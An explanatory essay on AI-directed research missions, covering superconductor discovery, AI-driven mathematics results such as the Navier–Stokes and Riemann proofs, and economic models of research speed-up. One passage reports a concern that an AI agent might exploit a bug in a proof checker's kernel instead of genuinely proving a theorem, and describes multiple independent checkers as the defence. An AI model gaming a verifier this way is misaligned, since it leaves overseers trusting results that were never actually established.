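# Could advanced AI solve major scientific and engineering problems through directed research missions?

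## What the claim says and how the argument for it runs

A research mission is a programme that directs people, money and equipment at a stated goal, with a deadline or milestones by which outsiders can judge its success. The usual examples are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the Moon. In the 2020s several AI developers and forecasters began to argue that artificial intelligence would make such programmes far more productive. They say that AI directed at a goal such as curing a disease or building a fusion power plant could do decades of research in a few years.

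The claim comes in different strengths. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, holds that AI able to replace human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is more guarded in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little, and he expects the truth to be messy and to vary by task and field. The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything* (2026) is bolder. In it, Alexander Wissner-Gross announces a plan, written with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, to solve within a decade every problem that makes human life "short, expensive, or unfair", through fifteen "moonshots" with benchmarks and milestone dates.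 The moonshots include commercial fusion and decoding the communication of other species.

### What counts as a research mission

SuperC, a small mission now under way, has all the parts. It is a consortium of 14 research group leaders and more than 80 researchers in four countries. According to Aalto University's *How to search for a material that does not yet exist?* (2026), the consortium wants to find a superconductor (a material that carries electric current with no resistance) that works at room temperature and normal pressure. The deadline is 2033, when there should be little dispute about whether SuperC has met the goal.

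Official definitions of a mission require more organisation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires a co-ordinated package of measures with well-defined objectives and a defined time frame. The measures may span every stage from research to market deployment. Under this definition, neither a national strategy for green hydrogen nor a high-level committee is enough to make a mission. The European Commission (2024) associates the classic model with central command and a public agency that acts as co-ordinator, single buyer and main operator.

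Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012) point out in *Public R&D and social challenges* that the agencies that paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo also used the results. Each programme aimed at a single technological capability and ended once it had achieved it. Most goals that people now propose for missions lack a funder who will use the results, a single technological endpoint, or both.

In open-ended research, unlike in a mission, scientists choose their own questions and have no deadline. The border between the two is contested. Foray and colleagues describe a long struggle over the budget of the US National Institutes of Health, in which members of Congress and disease lobbies want programmes aimed narrowly at treatments, while many biomedical scientists reply that finding a cure is virtually impossible without first understanding the disease.

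A prize has a stated goal, like a mission, but its sponsor does not direct the work. The sponsor pays whoever produces the first or best solution, and competitors find their own funding and choose their own approach. Ordinary product development can be organized just like a mission, with managers, budgets and deadlines, but a company chooses its goals based on what it expects to sell, while a mission can pursue something that no customer will pay for.

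### Powerful AI, and how much of it exists

The argument for AI missions rests on what Amodei calls powerful AI, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". As he defines it, this AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It completes tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

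Amodei repeated this definition word for word in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that such AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further off.

The systems of late 2026 have part of it. By the start of that year, AI was already improving on mathematicians' best results. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic evaluators score them. Pushmeet Kohli leads science at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve. On more than fifty open mathematical problems, the system rediscovered the best known solution in 75 per cent of cases and beat it in 20 per cent. AI systems can also work together. Google's AI co-scientist, launched in 2025, is a team of agents that uses the existing literature to propose hypotheses and experimental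 protocols.

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) surveys the remaining properties. Agents already search the literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments and criticise one another's proposals. Hybrid systems connect these agents to laboratory robots. In software engineering, AI had moved by mid-2026 from tasks of seconds or minutes to projects of several hours, and the strongest models now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

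Breadth and independence are less well established. Jedlička still lists invented facts, limited robustness and the need for human oversight among the shortcomings, and leaves the human scientist to define the objective and supervise. Kohli reports that agents also tend to find solutions that violate assumptions the scientists had made but not written down. Overall, the definition fits mathematics and programming quite well, but fits less well as the work moves away from things a computer can check.

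### The research loop in one small case

Research proceeds in a loop. Someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis, designs and runs a test, and interprets the result, which usually raises the next question. In 2025, one pass through this loop that used AI produced two new superconductors.

An international group looked for superconductors in a family of metals whose atoms form a kagome lattice, a flat pattern of triangles that share corners. One member of the family, LaRu3Si2, was already known to superconduct below about 7 kelvin (room temperature is about 295 kelvin). To form a hypothesis about which others might, the group used machine learning to screen the whole family, then ran slower quantum-mechanical calculations on the promising members. They identified YRu3B2, a compound of yttrium, ruthenium and boron, as a likely superconductor below 3.37 kelvin.

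In *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025) describe how they made and tested YRu3B2. They melted the pure elements together with an electric arc on a water-cooled copper hearth, in argon, and remelted the lump several times to make it even. They confirmed its crystal structure with X-rays, then measured its magnetisation, heat capacity and electrical resistance as it cooled, in some runs to within a tenth of a degree of absolute zero. YRu3B2 does superconduct, but at 0.81 kelvin, about a quarter of the predicted temperature.

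The prediction was right that the compound would superconduct but far off on the temperature. The group also made LuRu3B2, a related compound containing lutetium, which the screening had passed over because its calculated atomic vibrations suggested the crystal might be unstable in the cold. It superconducts at 0.95 kelvin, slightly higher than the compound the screening had picked. The filter was therefore rejecting good candidates, and the next round can start from that finding.

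Machine learning did only part of one step here. People chose the family, ran the furnace and interpreted the measurements. Amodei stresses that he wants to think of AI instead as a "virtual biologist" that performs the whole research loop, including designing experiments and running them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. The large predicted gains depend on that wider role.

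### Three finish lines

Some people count a problem as solved once there is an answer, others once there is a working demonstration, and others only once the solution is used at scale. The choice hardly matters in pure mathematics, where a correct proof is all that is needed, but it matters a great deal for a room-temperature superconductor.

If a predicted compound is enough of an answer, candidates already exist. *AI-Guided Computational Design of a Room-Temperature, Ambient-Pressure Superconductor Candidate* (Ding, 2026) presents "Grokene", a graphene-derived structure proposed by a workflow built on a language model. The calculations give a critical temperature of around 310 kelvin, although they put the transition that an experimenter could observe at a lower temperature. There is no sample. A computed temperature alone is little reason for excitement, since the one calculated for YRu3B2,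 a simple metal, was four times the measured value.

Answers of this kind have become very easy to produce. According to *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026), theorists predict materials orders of magnitude faster than laboratories make them. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) filtered 4.4 million simulated crystal structures by whether a laboratory could make them, which left 24 strong candidates. In *Introductory Notes* (2026), Manyika, a senior Google executive and an enthusiast for AI in science, also lists simulated breakthroughs that do not match reality among the field's recent embarrassments.

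A working demonstration is a sample that other laboratories can reproduce. YRu3B2 meets this standard at its own modest temperature. A University of Tokyo group, in *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2* (2025), found the transition at 0.7 kelvin, and *YRu3B2* (2025) identifies the compound as a superconductor as well. (The second of these cites another machine-learning prediction, of 2.121 kelvin, which was also too high.)

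*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System at High-pressure Conditions* (2025) describes a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen that theorists had predicted and experimenters then made. It superconducts at 298 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, but the experimenters saw its structure survive only down to 194 gigapascals, nearly two million times atmospheric pressure. The result might meet the goal of "a room-temperature superconductor", but it doesn't meet SuperC's goal, which includes the words "normal pressure". Even at such high pressures, experimenters have made and characterised only a few dozen of the thousands of superconductors that theorists have predicted, according to *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025).

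Using a room-temperature superconductor at scale would require kilometres of affordable wire, in cables and magnets that last. In the 1980s researchers developed ceramic superconductors that work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196 °C, which is far easier to reach than the few degrees above absolute zero that older materials need. Aalto University reports that technical and economic difficulties have slowed the adoption of these ceramics ever since, and that niobium and its alloys are still the most commonly used superconductors. A reproducible sample of a room-temperature superconductor would be a major discovery, but researchers would still have to turn it into affordable, durable cables and magnets.

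Speeding up a research programme is also different from completing it. AI has plainly sped up the search for superconductors. According to Zhang (2026), *机器学习筛选出两种新型超导材料，为寻找室温超导体提供新路径*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, scientists know of more than 7,000 superconductors and found only 20 of them through theoretical prediction, so two more from one screening effort is real progress. But neither works much above one kelvin, and the goal is room temperature, about 300 times higher.

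A faster search also does not guarantee that there is something to find. Sixteen researchers have argued in a journal article, which TU Graz summarises, that no fundamental physical law rules out superconductivity at ambient temperature, but this does not show that a suitable material exists. Machine learning at present mostly finds conventional superconductors, the kind that physicists already understand. If SuperC needs an unconventional superconductor, for which no established theory exists, a search ten times faster could still cover the wrong materials.

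A programme can also speed up its field but miss its goal. The Human Brain Project set out to simulate the entire human brain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* (2026), the project ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, having made significant advances in neuroscience without achieving the simulation.

### The argument in four premises

The case for AI missions concerns one problem and one finish line at a time.

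1. The capability premise: AI can do most of the thinking that research on the problem requires.
2. The shortage premise: a shortage of such thinking is a main reason why progress is slow.
3. The supply premise: people and machines can supply whatever else the research needs, or find a way to avoid it, fast enough.
4. The mission premise: a directed mission is a good way to apply AI to the problem.

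The conclusion is that a research mission using advanced AI could solve the problem far sooner than research otherwise would, in years rather than the decades people now expect.

Anyone who assumes that powerful AI exists has more or less accepted the capability premise, because the definition of powerful AI includes it. The other three premises are still open, and their defenders give separate reasons for each.

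Wissner-Gross and Diamandis make the strongest claim for the shortage premise, calling scarce expert attention the "final bottleneck". Amodei makes a narrower case from biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a natural part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used as a general gene-editing tool. He thinks a larger number of talented researchers could make discoveries of this type at ten times the present rate or more.

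Amodei himself raises the best objections to the supply premise. He lists what intelligence cannot simply replace: the speed at which cells, animals and hardware operate, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He replies that intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these limits over time, for instance through new laboratory methods that make some animal experiments unnecessary.

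Fist, Burga and Hwang defend the mission premise in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. They argue that many benefits of AI may arrive late or never if left to commercial incentives alone, because markets undersupply public goods and risky research.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If the capability premise is false, a mission gets good assistants, but its pace still depends on the people who do the hard thinking. If a shortage of thinking isn't what holds the problem back, more thinking changes little. Amodei himself compares this to an air force hiring pilots when it has run out of planes. If the supply premise is false, answers go unused until a furnace, a clinical trial or a building permit is available. This premise also fails when physics rules out the goal, since nobody can supply a material that cannot exist. If only the mission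 premise is false, AI may still solve the problem quickly, through companies or scientists who follow their curiosity, but a directed programme is the wrong way to go about it.

Each premise can also hold in one field and fail in another. AI can do much of the thinking in mathematics, where a program can check each step of a proof, but may do much less of it for unconventional superconductors, where there is no settled theory to compute with. Amodei does not see the shortage in particle physics that he sees in biology, because physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Producing a proof takes little beyond computers, whereas testing a cancer treatment takes patients and time to see what happens to them. A mission suited Apollo because its funder wanted one capability and was ready to use it. Foray and colleagues observe that limiting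 climate change would require many companies and governments to replace technologies they already own with new ones, and no mission director can order them to.

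## Problems that can be solved inside a computer: mathematics, algorithms and cryptography

The best evidence for the capability premise, that AI can do most of the thinking a research problem requires, comes from mathematics, algorithm design and cryptography. In 2026, AI systems settled questions in these fields that had been open for decades, and in one case 167 years. Most were checkable problems, meaning a program can test a proposed solution quickly and reliably, even if finding one is hard.

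### How a search campaign works

The method goes back to FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be picked from a grid so that no three lie on a line. Each point in the grid has n coordinates, each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, but checking one set is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program goes through the pairs and looks for that third point in the set. A set of 500 points has about 125,000 pairs, which a program can check in a fraction of a second.

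FunSearch turns this cheap check into a search:

1. A language model receives some of the best programs so far for building such sets, and writes a new one.
2. An evaluator runs the new program, checks that the resulting set obeys the rule, and counts its points.
3. The system discards programs that fail and keeps the good ones in a pool.
4. The next prompt draws on that pool, and the cycle starts again.

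FunSearch can succeed even if nearly all the programs its language model writes are bad, because an evaluator discards those and later attempts build on the rare improvements. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow as the dimension n increases.

AlphaEvolve, which came later, runs the same cycle on a wider range of problems. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Nobody had improved on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years.

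Records in such fields are now broken quickly. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each node has a limited number of links and any node can reach any other in a limited number of steps. Mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of the two limits. DeBardeleben counted 192 new records in the table's log for January to early October 2026, across 80 of the 126 entries. He adds that the older history is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause.

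### What a proof in Lean guarantees

A program can count the size of a network or a cap set, but a proof has no such score, and a human referee may need months to decide whether a long one is right. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lets a computer check proofs. It dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). A human or an AI writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted.

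If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from the axioms. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people must still confirm that this formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This is easy to get wrong. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 minus 3 equals 0, so a careless translation can turn a hard claim into a trivial one. But a theorem's statement is usually short even when its proof is enormous, so people have little to read.

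The kernel could also contain a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Some mathematicians began to worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. The usual precaution is to run important proofs through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also written a checker, con-leche, that is formally verified.

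Lean can also be used during a search, as the evaluator is in FunSearch. For a set of ten proofs it published in August 2026, OpenAI gave its agents Lean as a tool so they could find mistakes while working.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made them the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The question is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can speed up without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can blow up.

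According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours that someone else had solved two Millennium problems. On 1 September, it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones and on several easier questions. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Because nobody knew the answer to the Navier–Stokes question, some groups tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others tried to disprove this.

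Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier, related problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. It moved agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later it collected each group's most useful ideas and gave them to the agents. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the start, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify it in Lean. Work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars.

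The agents relied heavily on human work. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in his 2021 dissertation and then with his adviser Diego Córdoba, had developed a technique that stacks infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that their combination blows up. Their results needed an outside force that was not smooth, while the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI campaign closed this remaining gap, so the 88 hours cover the last step of a line of research that had taken people years. Two other researchers, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were following the same approach with AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI benefited from their work. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of it, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

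OpenAI's proof has a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force.

### Four thousand open problems

OpenAI's next large effort had almost the opposite design. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing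 at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 results as full solutions and 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. One of the full solutions concerns equations built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication. The model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. Leech and colleagues count only 21 per cent of the results as counterexamples. This matters because a machine can sometimes find a counterexample by trying many cases, whereas a general proof needs an argument that covers all cases at once.

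Only part of the collection has been formalised in Lean. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of 719 manuscripts, of which 300, or 42 per cent, have formalised headline results. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, puts the share at about 60 per cent when counted by family. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs on this scale as normal for advanced mathematics.

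### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the prime numbers. A formula gives roughly how many primes lie below a number x, and the size of its error depends on where a function called the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of the plane, where the horizontal coordinate (the "real part") runs from 0 to 1. Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

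One of OpenAI's October papers proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. No one had previously ruled out zeros in a band of fixed width within the strip. The result limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to x to roughly x to the power 7/8. The full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly the square root of x. For x equal to 10¹⁶, the first limit is about 100 trillion and the second about 100 million.

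Alpöge published a proof of the full hypothesis six weeks later, on 20 November, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started Claude on a simpler version of the setting, then steered it towards one in which two ideas could perhaps be combined. Claude contributed a key suggestion near the end.

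The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no readable paper. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce one but gave up on a text of more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". At 100 pages a day, a referee would need nearly seven years to read it.

Checking the Lean version of the proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) reports that dozens of volunteers compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement. One of the checkers went through the complete proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's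 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). So the hypothesis is true, but nobody yet has a readable account of why, and 25 Fields medalists had already declared in September that understanding is the real goal of mathematics.

### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message confirm who sent it and that nobody has altered it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers count key strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the work to its square root.

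The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the prompts included "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

An attack like this is somewhat harder to check than a proof in Lean, because running it against a full-strength key may still take too much computation. Cryptographers usually test an attack on smaller keys and calculate how much more computation larger keys would require. But all of this happens on a computer, and the answer is useful as soon as it is known. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so its designers could drop it, but replacing a scheme already in millions of devices would take far longer.

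### What the campaigns show about missions

The Navier–Stokes campaign ran much like a research mission. The goal was fixed, since the Clay Institute had specified in 2000 exactly which statements would count as an answer. Results were easy to check, so OpenAI could run 10,000 agents without hiring many referees. The work also needed no physical experiments, so OpenAI could give the Euler result to the other agents as soon as it came in, whereas a materials scientist has to wait for a sample. OpenAI also moved resources to the most promising line as soon as an early result pointed to it, as a good mission director would.

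The other successes look less like missions. Alpöge had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since he was a student, and he worked on it with Claude rather than a consortium. In the 4,000-problem run, OpenAI hardly had to choose a goal. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, a sponsor can try every problem on the list and has much less reason to pick one and organise people around it. A directed mission is more useful when a problem takes millions of dollars of computing, as Navier–Stokes did. So the 2026 results are much better evidence for the capability premise than for the mission premise.

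### Were the problems selected to suit AI?

A sceptic can object that these successes are weak evidence about research in general, because the problems were selected for features that suit AI. Mathematics is unusual in needing no experiments, and within any field a company can publish its successes without reporting the rest.

Concern about unreported failures was justified for much of the year. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems on which the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison understood each solution to have cost less than $2,000, but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. First Proof, a February challenge, was a fairer test. Mathematicians chose ten research-level questions that were unlikely to be in any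 model's training data and gave entrants a week to solve them. AI models solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

The 4,000-problem run is more informative because OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried. The 372 results amount to about 9 per cent of the total, and the full solutions to about 6 per cent. More than nine in ten problems yielded nothing that OpenAI chose to publish, so evidently a problem can be too hard even in a field that needs no experiments. The success rate also depends on which problems are included, and Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45 per cent. OpenAI released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the solved problems, so outsiders can learn little about why the model failed on the unsolved ones.

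Most of these attempts were small, however. Three hours of computing is very little for a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades, and the hardest results of the year took much more computing. OpenAI says that the 7/8 result on the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, and the Navier–Stokes result took thousands of agents. The Riemann hypothesis went from a partial result to a full proof in six weeks. A larger effort or a newer model may well solve a problem that one agent fails to solve in a few hours.

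That reply is largely convincing for mathematics, but large efforts can fail too. More than half of the 300 billion tokens in OpenAI's September campaign went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and the Euler result is the only other solution the company reported from it. (It did pull agents off the other Millennium problems early, so this wasn't much of a test.)

The sceptic has a stronger case on the choice of fields. None of these results shows that AI can reason equally well in a field where a wrong idea takes months to expose. They do show that AI can produce original work at the highest level in mathematics, and Riemann's conjecture, which dates from 1859, was not chosen to suit language models. More than half of the October manuscripts had no Lean proof, yet readers found only a few serious errors in the first days. This suggests that the models do not depend entirely on a checker,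 but the evidence is weak because hardly anyone had had time to read the manuscripts.

### Which other fields share these features

Algorithm design and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software or hardware behaves correctly, are close to pure mathematics in this respect. Much of programming is too, although a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong in a case nobody tested. Finding security flaws is another good fit, because an input that triggers the flaw proves that it exists. The bugs in Lean's kernel were found this way.

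Machine learning research also runs largely on computers. DeBardeleben cites the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. It starts from an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, analyses the result and drafts a paper. Checking an idea can mean training a model, which takes more time and money than checking a proof but doesn't require a laboratory. This is one reason some forecasters expect AI to speed up AI research itself.

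In fields that rely on simulation, a computer can also score thousands of candidate materials or drug molecules, and a search like FunSearch's can run on those scores. But the scores are only as accurate as the simulation's model of the world. The temperature calculated for the superconductor YRu3B2 was far too high, and nothing inside the computer revealed the error. A system that searches for the highest predicted temperature will partly select for such errors, so someone has to make and measure a sample to check the prediction.

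## How much faster research goes when thinking becomes cheap

Proving theorems, as AI systems did in 2026, requires little besides thinking. Most science and engineering also requires someone to grow cells, melt metal or wait for patients to recover, so cheap thinking speeds up only part of the work. According to the shortage premise, that part matters a great deal, because a shortage of thinking is a main reason progress is slow.

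Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much sooner researchers reach a goal if they get more or better thinking while everything else stays the same. These returns are very high for someone trying to prove a theorem, but may be close to zero for a laboratory whose only furnace is booked until spring.

### Amodei's five limits

Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can do, and calls the list a guess.

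1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last. A large project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists are short of it, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent ones would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
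3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
4. Constraints from humans. The law sets requirements for clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts, all of which work well technically.
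5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must spend a minimum amount of energy on each bit it erases.

Amodei still thinks biology is short of talent, for three reasons that one could check in other fields too. A tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. And the successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so a lack of money wasn't what held discoveries back.

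These signs of a shortage are reasonable, but none is strong. Researchers who have made one discovery tend to get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. Hindsight also makes missed connections look easier than they were, because people remember the connections that worked and forget the many that would have led nowhere. Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up in biology rather than a hundredfold one, because researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment some minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce.

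### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, describes how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking followed by a six-month experiment. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, that step takes about 18 days and the project takes 6.6 months instead of 12, which is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time at all, the experiment still takes six months, so the project can never run more than twice as fast.

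If a step takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. However large s gets, the speedup stays below 1 / (1 − p). Faster thinking can therefore speed up a project tenfold only if thinking takes up more than nine-tenths of the project's time to begin with.

Slowing thinking down can affect a project much more than speeding it up by the same factor. In the example above, thinking ten times more slowly stretches the project from 12 months to 66, which is 5.5 times as long, while thinking ten times faster makes it only 1.8 times as fast. This weakens a common argument for large gains. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, and gives this as a reason to expect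 a large effect in the other direction.

### Jones's model of research

Real projects have many steps, and a laboratory that saves money on one can spend it on another. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models both in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He opens by quoting Amodei's remarks on marginal returns and then tries to quantify them.

Jones treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data, writing code and testing a prototype. People can do every task on the list, and machines can do some of them. "Machines" here means AI but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up a field:

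- the automation share, γ (gamma), which is the fraction of tasks that machines perform;
- machine productivity, M, which is how good machines are on average at those tasks;
- the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta), which is how badly the weakest tasks hold back the whole.

The third is the least familiar. Suppose a team has two tasks, and its output is 1 at the first and 100 at the second. If θ is 1, the overall result is the ordinary average, 50.5, and strength at one task makes up for weakness at the other. If θ is 0, the result is the geometric mean, 10. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, 1.98, so the team gains little from its strength at the second task. As θ falls further, the result approaches 1, the output at the weaker task. Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1.

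In symbols, the rate of progress is

Ż = ζ Z^φ [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the researchers want to improve, such as how long patients survive a certain cancer, and Ż is the speed at which it improves. r(j) is the output at task j, and the integral averages over all tasks. Output is the machine's productivity at the task times the amount of machinery, or human productivity times the amount of labour if a person does the task. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if it makes it harder, and ζ (zeta) is a constant. Jones assumes θ is below zero. He also assumes that a team divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible, and uses a machine only where it is cheaper than a person.

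This implies that, for small improvements, making machines 1 per cent better speeds up progress by 1 per cent times the machines' share of research spending. In US and OECD figures, labour accounts for about two-thirds of that spending, which leaves about one-third for everything else. So a 1 per cent improvement in machines speeds up progress by about a third of 1 per cent. The return shrinks as machines improve, because better machines do the same work for less money and take a smaller share of the budget.

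### The numbers for very good machines

For θ = −1 and infinitely good machines, the model reduces to a short formula. Let s be the machines' share of spending at the start, and let ρ (rho) be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (ρ × (1 − s))²

If s is one-third and people keep all their present tasks, machines that were infinitely good at everything they do now would make research only 1 / (2/3)², or 2.25, times as fast.

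The square comes from two separate gains of 1.5 times. When θ is −1, the machines' tasks take up one-third of the time, the same as their share of the budget. If those tasks take no time, the work runs 1.5 times as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts. The team also no longer has to pay for machines, so it can spend 1.5 times as much on people, and Jones assumes that 1.5 times as many people finish their tasks 1.5 times as fast.

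The second gain, from using the money saved to speed up the remaining tasks, is doubtful for some of them. More staff can interview more patients, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster. The table below gives Jones's upper limits next to the limits without this gain.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Upper limit in Jones's model | Upper limit if money cannot speed up the rest |
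|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 80% | 56 times | 7.5 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 15 times |

Jones takes a tenfold acceleration as his threshold for "transformative" AI because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by roughly ten to twenty times. Reaching that threshold requires ρ × 2/3 to be at most 1/√10, or about 0.32, so ρ can be at most about 0.47. This means AI has to take over at least 53 per cent of what human researchers now do, however capable it is. If money can't speed up the remaining tasks, the minimum rises to 85 per cent.

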